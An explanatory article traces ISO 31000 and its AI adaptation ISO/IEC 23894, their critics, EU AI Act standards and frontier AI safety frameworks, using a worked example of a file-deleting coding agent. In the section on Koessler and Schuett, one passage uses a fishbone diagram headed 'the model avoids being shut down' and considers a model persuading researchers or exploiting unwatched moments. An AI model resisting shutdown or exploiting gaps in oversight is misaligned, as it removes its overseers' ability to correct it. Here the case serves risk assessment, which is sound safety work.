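# ISO 31000 as a template for AI risk management

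## The ISO 31000 process and its critics, from 2009 to the current revision

ISO 31000 is an international standard that offers any organisation guidelines for managing risk. It describes a cycle in which the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, looks for risks, studies them, compares them with that limit, and acts on those that exceed it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2009 and the second in 2018. Because the cycle can be applied to any subject, people who want to manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have used it as a template. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published an adaptation for AI, ISO/IEC 23894.

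ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). Committees of experts from the member countries write the standards, and a draft needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote (ISO, 2026). Many ISO standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality management, set requirements, so an outside auditor can check a company against them and issue a certificate. ISO 31000 is only a guideline. Its advice is worded with "should", and it leaves so much to the organisation's judgement that an auditor would have no fixed requirement to check. On the catalogue page for *Risk management* (2018), ISO rules out certification but offers the standard as guidance for audit programmes. A company that says it follows ISO 31000 therefore cannot support the claim with an ISO 31000 certificate.

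### From an Australian and New Zealand standard to an international one

ISO 31000 began as AS/NZS 4360, a joint standard of Australia and New Zealand first published in 1995. When the responsible committee revised it in 2004, it decided to press for an international standard and adopt that, instead of revising its own again in 2009. ISO set up a working group in 2005 and used the 2004 text as its first draft, according to the preface of Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (2009), the local printing of the first edition. In *ISO 31000:2009*, Grant Purdy (2010), one of the standard's main architects, reports seven drafts over four years and input from hundreds of risk professionals.

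The 2009 edition had a new definition of risk, explicit principles and far more advice on management arrangements. But the preface describes the process itself as identical to the one in AS/NZS 4360:2004, so the steps people now apply to AI are in substance more than twenty years old.

The second edition began as a limited revision, which ISO's risk management committee agreed on in Chicago in September 2013 and widened in Paris in March 2015, according to Continuity Forum's *Revision of ISO 31000 Risk Management Guidelines*. The foreword to BSI's *Risk management* (2018), the British printing of the second edition, lists four changes: a review of the principles, more weight on leadership by top management, more weight on repeating the steps as knowledge changes, and a shorter text. A marked-up comparison from ISO shows that the second edition cut the 29 defined terms of 2009 to eight and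 the eleven principles to eight, and removed an annex on the characteristics of advanced risk management. The cuts took out the definitions of risk criteria, risk evaluation and residual risk, all of which later writers on AI rely on.

A commentator on the website of the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) was not convinced that the revision would bring real improvement. The commentator recommended the standard to newcomers but told users of the 2009 edition that there was no rush to switch.

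### Two meanings of "risk"

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to a note to the definition, an effect is a deviation from the expected, which can be positive, negative or both. Under this definition, the possibility that demand for a firm's new product will far exceed its plan is a risk, as is the possibility that demand will collapse. Risk is also relative to somebody's objectives, in practice those of the organisation that runs the process.

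Safety engineers define risk differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same wording. This definition excludes good outcomes and includes harm to anyone, whether or not anybody's objectives mention that person. The difference matters when a company has to decide whose losses to count.

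### Principles, framework and process

The BSI text has three parts: principles, a framework and a process. Under the eight principles, risk management should be integrated into all the organisation's activities, structured and comprehensive, customised, inclusive of stakeholders, and dynamic; it should also use the best available information, allow for human behaviour and culture, and improve continually. The framework covers the management arrangements. Top managers commit to risk management, build it into the organisation's governance, fund it, give named "risk owners" authority over particular risks, and periodically check whether the arrangements still serve their purpose. The process is what people do about a particular risk. An organisation can run it many times within one framework, for a strategy, a project or a single product.

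A hypothetical example, with invented figures, makes the process easier to follow. A company sells a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits software on a customer's machine with little supervision. In 40 sessions a year, the agent deletes data the customer wanted to keep, and each incident costs the company $5,000 in refunds and recovery work.

The company begins with scope, context and criteria. Scope means the activities, decisions and period under study, which here are accidental deletions by the agent over one year. Context means the external factors (law, contracts, customers' expectations) and internal factors (culture, skills, systems) that affect them. Risk criteria are the terms the organisation will use to judge whether a risk is significant or acceptable. To set them, it has to decide how to measure consequences and likelihood, over what time, and how to treat several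 risks in combination. It should do this at the start and review the criteria as it goes. The company decides to tolerate an expected cost of up to $100,000 a year. ISO 31000 doesn't supply that limit; the organisation sets it and should consider its obligations and stakeholders' views when doing so.

Next comes risk assessment, which is ISO's name for three steps together: identification, analysis and evaluation.

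Identification means finding and describing the risks, including those whose sources the organisation does not control. The people doing it should consider causes, events, vulnerabilities and early signs of new risks, as well as their own biases and the limits of their knowledge. The first edition warns that a risk missed at this stage will not be included in later analysis. Our company reads its support tickets and finds that when a customer asks the agent to tidy a folder, it sometimes removes files that exist nowhere else.

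In the analysis step, the organisation works out how the risk arises and, where possible, how large it is. It considers likelihood, consequences, the controls already in place and how well they work, and how much confidence the estimate deserves. The methods can be qualitative, quantitative or mixed. The coding company has 40 cases to count, and at $5,000 each they make $200,000 a year. If the company also ran the agent on dummy folders to see how often it deletes the wrong thing, AI developers would call that a model evaluation, and under ISO 31000 it would count as a risk analysis technique. ISO 31000 acknowledges that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, and it recommends a combination of techniques where the consequences are severe. The difficulty is far worse for the most capable AI models.

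In risk evaluation, the organisation compares that result with its criteria. It can then decide to do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk more, keep the existing controls, or reconsider its objectives. In the example, $200,000 is twice the company's limit, so the company turns to treatment.

ISO 31000 lists seven treatment options, which an organisation can combine. For the coding agent they might look like this:

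- avoiding the risk by not starting or not continuing the activity (withdraw the agent from sale);
- taking or increasing the risk to pursue an opportunity (let the agent work faster with fewer checks, if customers would pay for the speed);
- removing the risk source (take away the agent's permission to delete files);
- changing the likelihood (make the agent ask before each deletion);
- changing the consequences (keep a copy of every deleted file for a month);
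- sharing the risk (buy insurance, or divide the losses by contract);
- retaining the risk by informed decision (carry on and pay).

The company chooses the confirmation step, which reduces cases from 40 to 10 a year and the cost to $50,000. The risk that remains after treatment is called the residual risk. Here it is under the limit, so the company accepts it, which is the last option on the list.

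ISO 31000 advises organisations to weigh the benefits of a treatment against its costs and drawbacks. The confirmation step saves $150,000 a year, so on money alone it pays if the engineering and the annoyance to customers cost less than that. But money alone should not decide the matter. The 2009 edition stated this more sharply than its successor, noting that severe but rare risks can justify treatment that makes no economic sense. The standard also warns that treatments can fail or create new risks. For example, customers who see a confirmation box fifty times a day may stop reading it.

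A larger gap in the company's sum is that the $5,000 covers only what a deletion costs the company, so a customer who loses a year of research and never complains adds nothing to it. That loss is plainly part of the risk under the safety definition. Under ISO 31000, it counts only if the company makes its customers' interests one of its objectives or takes seriously the advice to consider stakeholders. The first edition recommended that decisions consider how far other parties tolerate risks they bear without benefiting from them; the second refers more vaguely to consequences for "external and internal stakeholders". A careless company can therefore leave out its customers' losses and still complete every step of the process.

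Three activities run alongside all the steps. In communication and consultation, the organisation explains its reasoning to the people concerned and collects their views. Under the 2009 definition, consultation binds anyone very little, since it works "through influence rather than power" and is not joint decision-making. Monitoring and review means checking, on a plan and with named people responsible, whether the treatments work and whether circumstances have changed. For example, if use of the coding agent doubled and the accident rate stayed the same, the 10 cases would become 20 and the cost would return to the $100,000 limit. In recording and reporting, the organisation keeps records for managers and stakeholders, and considers how sensitive the information is when deciding what to disclose.

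### The objections, and what defenders reply

Critics first attacked the definition of risk. In *ISO 31000*, an essay on the first edition, John Adams pointed out that no ordinary dictionary defines risk this way, because in everyday English the word means the chance of something bad. COSO, the American body behind a rival framework, also treated risk as negative at the time. A British guide that promised compatibility with both frameworks therefore had two meanings for "risk".

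SafetyAtWorkBlog's *New ISO risk management standard* (2009) reports a talk in which Purdy explained that the definition of risk was changed to move the emphasis from "the event" to "the effect". A manager who thinks in effects asks what a fire would do to the organisation's plans, and what else could do the same, rather than whether there will be a fire. Purdy also presented the standard as the start of an effort to clear up the many conflicting definitions then in use, and acknowledged that it would be hard for people whose fields had their own terminology.

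Adams's appeal to the dictionary is not a very strong argument, since technical fields often redefine common words. Terje Aven, a risk scientist at the University of Stavanger, criticised ISO's risk vocabulary in 2011 and again in *The flaws of the ISO 31000 conceptualisation of risk* (Aven, 2017), a two-page piece in an engineering journal. The definition does cause a problem when read literally. If an effect is a deviation from the expected, and the coding company expects 40 deletions a year, then the $200,000 is not a risk, and only a departure from it would be. Practitioners avoid this problem because another note to the definition describes risk in terms of its sources, events, consequences and likelihood, which is close to the safety engineers' meaning, with gains added.

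Most users will recognise the complaint that the standard is vague. Adams counted 34 uses of "appropriate" and 33 of "effective" in the 26 pages of the first edition, along with some of "relevant", "acceptable" and "tolerable". He compared such words to the inkblots of a Rorschach test, in which different people see different things. The count is only half serious, and a text for every organisation in the world cannot specify what is appropriate in each. The 2009 edition also states expressly that it does not aim for uniformity. As a result, two companies could face the same risk, follow the guidelines faithfully and reach opposite decisions, because each decision depends on criteria the company wrote for itself.

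By 2023 some risk specialists had come to see the standard's generality as a failing. Carl Gibson, Jason Brown and Elizabeth Gibson wrote a white paper, *The Case for Reform*, whose arguments appear in New Zealand Security Magazine's *ISO 31000:2018 must be reformed! Risk and resilience experts make the case* (2023). They argued that the generic guidance helped the early editions spread among people who knew little about risk, but has since become a weakness. They said much of the standard was conjecture based on untested assumptions, and that it ignored good research on uncertainty. They also blamed it for a habit of filling in "risk registers", or lists of risks, instead of managing the risks, and judged its processes too linear for complex conditions.

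Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. The criticism about lists applies to the 2009 edition, which made "a comprehensive list of risks" the aim of identification, but the 2018 edition dropped that sentence. The 2018 edition also partly addresses the criticism about linearity by describing the process as iterative in practice. However, saying that steps repeat does not provide a method for handling interconnected or fast-moving risks.

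The criticism that ISO 31000 lacks evidence is harder to answer. The Australian and New Zealand printing of the first edition opened with a list of 18 benefits, from better governance to smaller losses, and offered no evidence for them. The second edition dropped the list but still asserts that risk management "improves performance", and its bibliography has a single entry, a companion standard on assessment techniques. In 2010 Purdy cited the standard's reception as evidence of its success, since most decision-makers seemed to welcome it and reviews were good, but this shows only that it was popular. Testing whether adoption improves outcomes would require comparing organisations that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not, and published studies of that kind are hard to find. The process can still be useful without such studies, since much of it is close to common sense, and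 few people would defend managing risks without looking for them first. But a recommendation to adopt ISO 31000 rests on reasoning and experience, with little measurement to support it.

A last group of objections concerns the authority of standards. In *The strong power of standards in the safety and risk fields*, Aven and Ylönen (2019) used ISO 31000 as their case. They observed that its influence was growing despite rather strong criticism of its quality, and asked whether such standards threaten the proper development of the field. This could happen because a committee settles a standard by consensus and vote, so the text records what enough members could accept. Once companies have built their procedures around it, better ideas have to wait for the next revision. Purdy saw the same consensus as a strength and called the result globally accepted. Adams questioned who had accepted it,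 since most people who deal with risk had never read it and the standard and its vocabulary together cost nearly 200 Swiss francs. The 2018 edition, which is 16 pages long, now costs 135 francs on its own.

The harm a poor standard does may depend on the kind of risk it covers. In *Standardization and Risk Governance* (2020), Olsen, Juhl and colleagues accept that standards make sense for purely technical devices, foods and medical equipment, where they have a basis in natural science, but warn that standardising complex and ambiguous risks could fail and do damage. The stakes are also higher when governments write such standards into their rules, a practice Ingvarson describes as debated in *Who influences standardisation processes* (2025).

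### The third edition

ISO confirmed the 2018 edition at its routine review in 2023 and now marks it as due for revision. A proposal for a third edition was registered on 30 November 2023 (Albanian standards body DPS, *ISO/PWI 31000*, 2023), at about the same time as the white paper. The project started on 11 October 2024, according to the German body's entry (DIN, *Risk management*). The committee draft, the first version sent to all the committee's members, went out for ballot on 7 January 2026, and comments closed by 1 March (Serbian standards body ISS, *Risk management*, 2026).

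In June 2026 ISO's project page still showed that stage, with the committee reviewing the draft. The committee has 62 participating countries and a working group devoted to the revision, for which ISO listed a virtual meeting on 26 August. The Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body for risk researchers, has liaison status and so can see the committee's documents, as can ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI. Two votes remain, one on a draft International Standard and one on a final draft, each with the 75% threshold. The first does not seem to have opened by December 2026.

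Details of what will change are not yet public. The project page reuses the abstract of the 2018 edition, including the date in its first sentence. Meanwhile, the current text is still being adopted. New Zealand, which helped start this line of standards in 1995, kept the 2009 edition as its national standard until Standards New Zealand's *Risk management* (2025) replaced it with the 2018 text.

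## The adaptation to AI in ISO/IEC 23894 and the European objection, from 2023

ISO/IEC 23894 came out in February 2023 as a companion to ISO 31000 and is hard to use without it. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI wrote it for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI systems. The standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), keeps the ISO 31000 definitions, including that of risk, and follows the clauses of the 2018 edition one by one. It refers readers to each matching clause and, for some, adds guidance on AI. It adds none to the clauses on implementing, evaluating and improving the management arrangements, or to three of the eight principles (integrated, structured and comprehensive, and customised).

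### What the AI text adds

The coding agent from the earlier example illustrates the additions. It deleted customers' files 40 times a year until a confirmation step cut that to 10.

In its guidance on communication and consultation, the subcommittee warns that an AI system can affect more people than the organisation first foresaw. This passage and those that follow also appear in CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition of the same text. The coding company, which had thought only of its customers, should also consider the people whose records are in the customers' folders and who have never heard of the agent. Stakeholders can help find problems in how an organisation collects data, define what counts as fair, and decide where a human should oversee an automated decision.

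For scope and context, the organisation should list where it develops or uses AI. It should consider laws specific to AI, contracts it might break if a system keeps learning after delivery, and expertise its staff may lose by relying on AI. If the AI system replaces an older one, the organisation can compare the risks of the two. For instance, a customer who used to employ junior programmers should take into account that they also deleted files by mistake.

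The clause on risk criteria recommends that organisations consider uncertainty in all parts of an AI system, including the data, the models and the people who label the data. It sets no limit of its own, so the company's limit of $100,000 a year would still apply.

ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk identification in more detail than ISO 31000 does. HITRUST's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a security firm's mapping of the standard to its own controls, lists sub-clauses on assets and their value, risk sources, and potential events and outcomes. In the example, the asset is the customer's data, the risk source is an agent with permission to delete files, the event is a deletion, and the outcome is the lost work.

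Two annexes help with this step. Annex A lists objectives an organisation may have for its AI systems, such as fairness, privacy, safety and robustness. Annex B lists common sources of risk, such as a high level of automation or a complex environment. Annex A affects what counts as a risk, because ISO defines risk by reference to objectives. Once the company adopts privacy as an objective, an agent that copies personal data to the wrong place becomes a risk even if the company loses no money. But the annex is only informative, so the company can ignore any objective it lists.

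Annex C gives an example of how the process fits the life cycle of an AI system, from the first idea through design, testing and deployment to retirement. The coding company might set its criteria when it first plans the agent, run the agent on dummy folders before release, and read support tickets afterwards. It would also have to repeat the analysis as the agent changes, because a count of 40 deletions a year describes last year's model and could stop being accurate after an update.

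### What it leaves open

A company can follow all the advice in ISO/IEC 23894 and still not know how much risk is too much or which tests would show that a system is safe enough. ISO 31000 has the same gap.

The subcommittee also seems to have written mainly with narrow AI systems in mind, such as a program that scores loan applicants. The text appeared less than three months after ChatGPT and focuses on specific use cases, biased data and automated decisions about people. A general-purpose model has no single use from which developers can work out who might be harmed. The subcommittee does advise developers to track further uses of their systems, but concedes that contracts and intellectual property can hinder this. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues, notes that existing international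 standards do not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

People often confuse ISO/IEC 23894 with ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets auditable requirements for an organisation's whole AI management system, including risk assessment.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead published a voluntary framework in January 2023, organized under four functions of its own: govern, map, measure and manage. It borrows mostly vocabulary from ISO. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) adapts its definition of risk from ISO 31000:2018, and the definition allows for good as well as bad consequences. The trade association ITI had welcomed this feature in the first draft and urged NIST to align the framework with ISO/IEC 23894, which was then still a draft. NIST has since published a table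 matching its framework to ISO/IEC 23894. The "govern" function corresponds largely to the ISO clauses on leadership and management arrangements.

### Whose risk the process measures

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a risk management system for "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems for recruitment and medical devices. The Act defines risk as safety engineers do, as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

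According to the JRC brief, standards for the Act must put the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals first, whereas existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The brief does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position, but Commission staff had made the same case in a webinar that May. The slides, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (European Commission, 2024), describe ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 as misaligned with the Act in four respects: their objectives and definition of risk, their focus on the organisation over the product, their preference for guidance over requirements, and gaps in what they cover. The ISO/IEC subcommittee had anticipated the first problem, and a note in its text warns that standards use "risk" in significantly different senses and that this often causes confusion.

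In the coding agent example, suppose each of the 10 deletions a year that remain after treatment costs the company $5,000 and the customer $60,000 in lost work, which nobody compensates. The company still records a loss of only $50,000 a year, half its $100,000 limit. With the customers' losses included, the total is 10 × $65,000, or $650,000 a year, which is six and a half times the limit. To bring that total under the limit, the company would have to cut deletions to one a year.

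The choice of treatment also changes. Suppose a backup of every deleted file would prevent all ten losses and cost $300,000 a year. A manager who counted only the company's money would refuse to spend $300,000 to save $50,000, but the same backup saves the company and its customers a combined $650,000. The $100,000 limit may have been meant for the company's own costs, and a company counting everybody's losses might choose a higher one, but it would then have to write down how much of its customers' money it is prepared to lose.

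### The reply that objectives can include other people

A company that follows ISO 31000 can still count harm to outsiders if it makes their interests one of its objectives. ISO/IEC 23894 encourages this by recommending that companies examine how their AI systems affect privacy, fairness, safety and human rights, and it mentions risks to individuals and societies alongside risks to the organisation. Because the standard does take outsiders into account, criticism of it can hardly go further than the JRC's "tend to".

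The text permits a company to count these harms but does not require it. Under the framework clause, the organisation's governing body defines the objectives and the appetite for risk, and the process clause refers to the AI risks to which organisations "are exposed". A company that counts its customers' losses arrives at $650,000 and keeps working on the problem. A competitor that leaves them out arrives at $50,000 and stops, and it can fairly say that it followed the same guidance. This may be enough for a conscientious company, but a legislator has to plan for less conscientious ones.

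Liability law can close part of the gap. If courts made the company pay the $60,000 each time, the loss would appear on its own books, and the company would count it under the ISO process without a change of definition. The European objection is therefore strongest where victims cannot sue or do not know that they should. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that a program was involved, and the employer may never pay for the harm.

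### A separate standard for the AI Act

Europe adopted the ISO/IEC text anyway. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and electrical matters, approved the voluntary guidance on 12 February 2024 as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, "without any modification". The European Commission explains that agreements with the international bodies allow this. National members in 34 countries had until August 2024 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it.

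Adoption gives the text no special status under the AI Act, however. The Act relies instead on harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal of the EU lists such a standard, a system built to it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. A document that contains only recommendations cannot provide that presumption, as the JRC paper points out.

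The Commission had asked for standards on ten topics, including risk management, in May 2023, nine months before the adoption. That month, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) found in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that the international standards under consideration only partly covered the Act's requirements. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC later declined to develop the risk management standard with ISO and IEC. It cited "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

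The result is the draft prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). It builds on product safety instead of ISO 31000, which it covers in a short annex. According to its scope clause, the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". A provider, meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, starts from the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider then identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks to people, tests the system, controls the risks, and judges the remaining risks individually and as a whole.

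The Act also narrows the options for treating risk. ISO 31000 lets a company choose freely among seven options, including buying insurance and accepting the risk. Article 9 of the Act sets an order, which the Commission's slides lay out: first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible; then add protective measures for the risk that design cannot eliminate; then inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system. If the coding agent fell under these rules, the company would have to consider removing the agent's permission to delete files before settling for a confirmation box. Insurance would not help the company comply, because it pays for a loss without making it less likely.

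The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, so providers still choose the levels themselves. They must take other people into account, though, because the definitions, which iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces, describe acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society".

The draft would not clearly cover the customer's $60,000 either. It takes its definition of harm from ISO/IEC Guide 51, but adds interference with fundamental rights and removes damage to property. Property damage, including damage to data, now counts only when it can lead to injury or to interference with somebody's rights. The loss of a clinic's patient records would qualify. A lawyer might argue that a company's loss of source code interferes with the right to property in the EU's Charter of Fundamental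 Rights, but that reading is not settled. A coding agent would probably not be a high-risk system anyway.

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for comment and a vote, known as the enquiry, on 7 May 2026. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July, while the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment until 11 November. No result seems to have been published by early December. The catalogue gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a standard for the Act skip its final vote after a positive enquiry, leaving the comments for the next version. If prEN 18228 takes that route, faults that reviewers found in 2026 could remain in the first published edition. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains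 that the Commission will then review the text before deciding whether to list it.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Only the standard on quality management had appeared by October. If prEN 18228 comes out on schedule, providers of AI for the listed uses will have eight months to put it into practice, less the time the Commission needs for its review. The standards request does not cover the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, for whom the Commission points to a code of practice instead.

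## Proposals and laws for frontier AI companies, from 2023

Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers have written proposals and laws specifically for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these documents resemble ISO 31000. Some cite the standard and borrow from it directly. Others follow its sequence of steps, from identification to treatment, without citing it. The rest resemble it only because almost any careful plan for handling danger involves looking for problems before fixing them.

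### Techniques from ISO's companion standard

The clearest borrowing from ISO 31000 came early, in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs as well as people or better on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett asked which techniques from older industries could help companies like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic assess catastrophic risks, such as several million deaths. They cite ISO 31000:2018 for the three steps of risk assessment and for much of their vocabulary, but they cite COSO, the body behind the rival American framework, when they define risk as the possibility of an undesired event. That definition leaves out good surprises.

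They started with the techniques in IEC 31010:2019, the companion standard on risk assessment techniques. They then searched finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which brought the total above 100, although IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones. They kept only techniques that work for risks to society as well as to a business, and that can handle unlikely but enormous events. They dropped techniques for preventing slips in routine work, and many for testing hardware, because neither kind of failure then seemed likely to cause an AI catastrophe. They sorted the remaining ten by ISO 31000 step.

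| ISO step | Technique | What people do | Advice to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Imagine several futures and look for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Start from a bad event and keep asking how it could happen | Recommended |
| Identification | Typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
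| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draw causes and consequences and how they interact | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collect and combine experts' forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how likely events are and how they affect each other | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Draw a risk's causes and consequences, with the controls on each side | Recommended |
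| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Work back from a bad event to the ways controls could fail | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Answer standard questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Place each risk on a grid, for example by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

For example, a team that plans to test an AI agent could use the fishbone method. The team writes "the model avoids being shut down" at the head of a diagram and draws branches for the model's abilities, the researchers and the test procedure. On the researchers' branch, it asks whether the model could persuade someone not to shut it down. On the procedure branch, it looks for moments when nobody is watching, such as a change of shift. The method is quick, but it can't represent feedback loops, such as rival companies pushing one another to take less care.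 It also misses any cause in a category the team forgot to draw.

Koessler and Schuett advised companies to combine several techniques and to assess risks before training a model and again before deploying it. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% before training. They wrote that risk managers in other fields would find their list of techniques obvious and that it would not be enough for catastrophic risks without model evaluations, which they left out because they were reviewing general techniques.

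The list offers least for risk evaluation, the step at which a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. A risk matrix can show that one risk is larger than another, but someone still has to decide which cells are unacceptable. This gap was already in the ISO steps that Koessler and Schuett adopted.

### The resemblance in company safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic followed within a year. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and did much to popularise these frameworks.

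In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) divide a typical framework into four components: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. They add in a footnote that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain the same four.

Company frameworks match ISO 31000 only loosely. In them, "risk assessment" mostly means testing a model for dangerous capabilities, which in ISO terms is part of risk analysis. Companies set their thresholds while identifying risks, whereas ISO 31000 advises organisations to set criteria beforehand. The frameworks' governance component corresponds to ISO 31000's advice on management arrangements, which is separate from its risk management process.

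The footnote also doesn't show that the companies learned anything from ISO. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, found that company frameworks generally neither cite nor build on the risk management literature. The common components are therefore better evidence that the ISO sequence is natural than that it was influential. The company frameworks and ISO 31000 also share a weakness. Alaga and colleagues point out that no universal standard defines an acceptable level of risk, so each developer decides for itself.

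### A stated limit and paired indicators

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, wanted to close that gap. Their design has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The sequence is close to ISO's, but they do not cite ISO 31000. They compare their steps with NIST's framework and with Raz and Hillson's 2005 review of risk management standards, which predates ISO 31000 by four years. They cite the 2009 edition of ISO's companion standard for the meaning of "risk identification", and mention ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 as texts developers could draw on.

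Risk identification starts with known risks from the literature. A developer may exclude one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Internal and outside experts then probe the model without a fixed list of dangers ("open-ended red teaming" in the paper). Finally, the developer models step by step how each serious risk could lead to harm, as nuclear engineers trace the paths from a failed valve to an accident.

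The second component begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk the developer commits not to exceed. In ISO 31000's terms, this is a risk criterion, but Campos and colleagues are much stricter about its form and want a probability and a severity over a stated period. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe the harm in words and attach a probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. They take this approach from aviation, where the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

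A developer can't directly measure the yearly probability that a model will cause a disaster, so it translates its risk tolerance into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator tracks the danger, usually through the model's score on a test. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a certain threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one.

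A company that knows any two of the tolerance, the level of danger and the strength of the safeguards can work out the third. For the coding agent from the earlier sections, the company's limit of $100,000 a year allows 20 deletions at $5,000 each. If tests suggest that the agent will attempt 40 deletions a year, the safeguards must stop at least half. If a new version would attempt 80, they must stop three quarters, which is the proportion the confirmation step stops. At 200 attempts they would have to stop 90%, so the company would need a stronger safeguard.

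The paper's fictional example concerns cyberattacks. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain "security level 3", a standard for protecting the model from theft. The aim is to keep the chance of the model causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

To connect those numbers, suppose that criminals who stole such a model would have a 10% chance of causing that much damage within the year. The yearly chance of theft would then have to stay below 10%. If level 3 security held it to 8%, the risk would be 0.8%, which is within the tolerance. Suppose the next model is better at hacking and raises the criminals' chance to 40%. With the same security, the risk would be 3.2%, more than three times the limit, and the developer would have to reduce the chance of theft to below 2.5%. If it couldn't, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development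 until it could.

But this pair covers only one path to harm. Protection against theft does not stop a paying customer from persuading the model to help with an attack. The developer needs a separate control indicator for that path, such as how often users get around the safeguards, and the combined risk from both paths has to stay within the same 1%. Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer divides among capabilities.

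Treatment means putting the required safeguards in place. Containment measures restrict access to the model, and deployment measures, such as filters and customer checks, limit what users can do with it. For very dangerous models, the developer would also need positive evidence that the model will not cause harm. Campos and colleagues noted that, as of early 2025, nobody had shown how to produce such evidence with high confidence.

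On governance, ISO 31000 already advises organisations to name risk owners. Campos and colleagues add people to challenge and check those owners. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the managers who own the risks but makes no risk decisions. The board oversees senior management, internal auditors report to a committee of the board, and outside auditors provide a further check. The company also discloses its risks, reports incidents and keeps a risk register. Critics of ISO 31000 blame such lists for replacing real management, but each entry in this register includes the indicators, the required safeguards and a plan with deadlines, which makes the list harder to fill in and forget.

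The design goes beyond ISO 31000 mainly by removing discretion. When a risk exceeds its limit, an organisation that follows ISO 31000 may reconsider its objectives or keep the risk by informed decision, whereas a developer that follows Campos and colleagues has fixed its response in advance. The limit also covers harm to society, so the developer cannot meet it by leaving out other people's losses, as the coding company did.

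Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, but until they do, each developer would choose its own. Outsiders could at least read that number and object to it, whereas now they have to guess it from the safeguards a company has picked. It is also unclear whether anyone can calculate the thresholds. My 10% and 40% would in practice be experts' estimates, and Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below the tolerance.

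### The European code and California's law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Under this chapter, a developer identifies "systemic" risks, analyses them, determines whether they are acceptable, and applies safety and security mitigations. These steps are very close to ISO's, as can be seen in the template company framework that METR (2025) based on the code.

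| ISO 31000 | Company frameworks, per Alaga and colleagues | Campos and colleagues | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk criteria | Thresholds, set during identification | Risk tolerance, set at the start of analysis | Risk tiers |
| Identification | Risk identification | Risk identification | Systemic risk identification |
| Analysis | Risk assessment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Systemic risk analysis |
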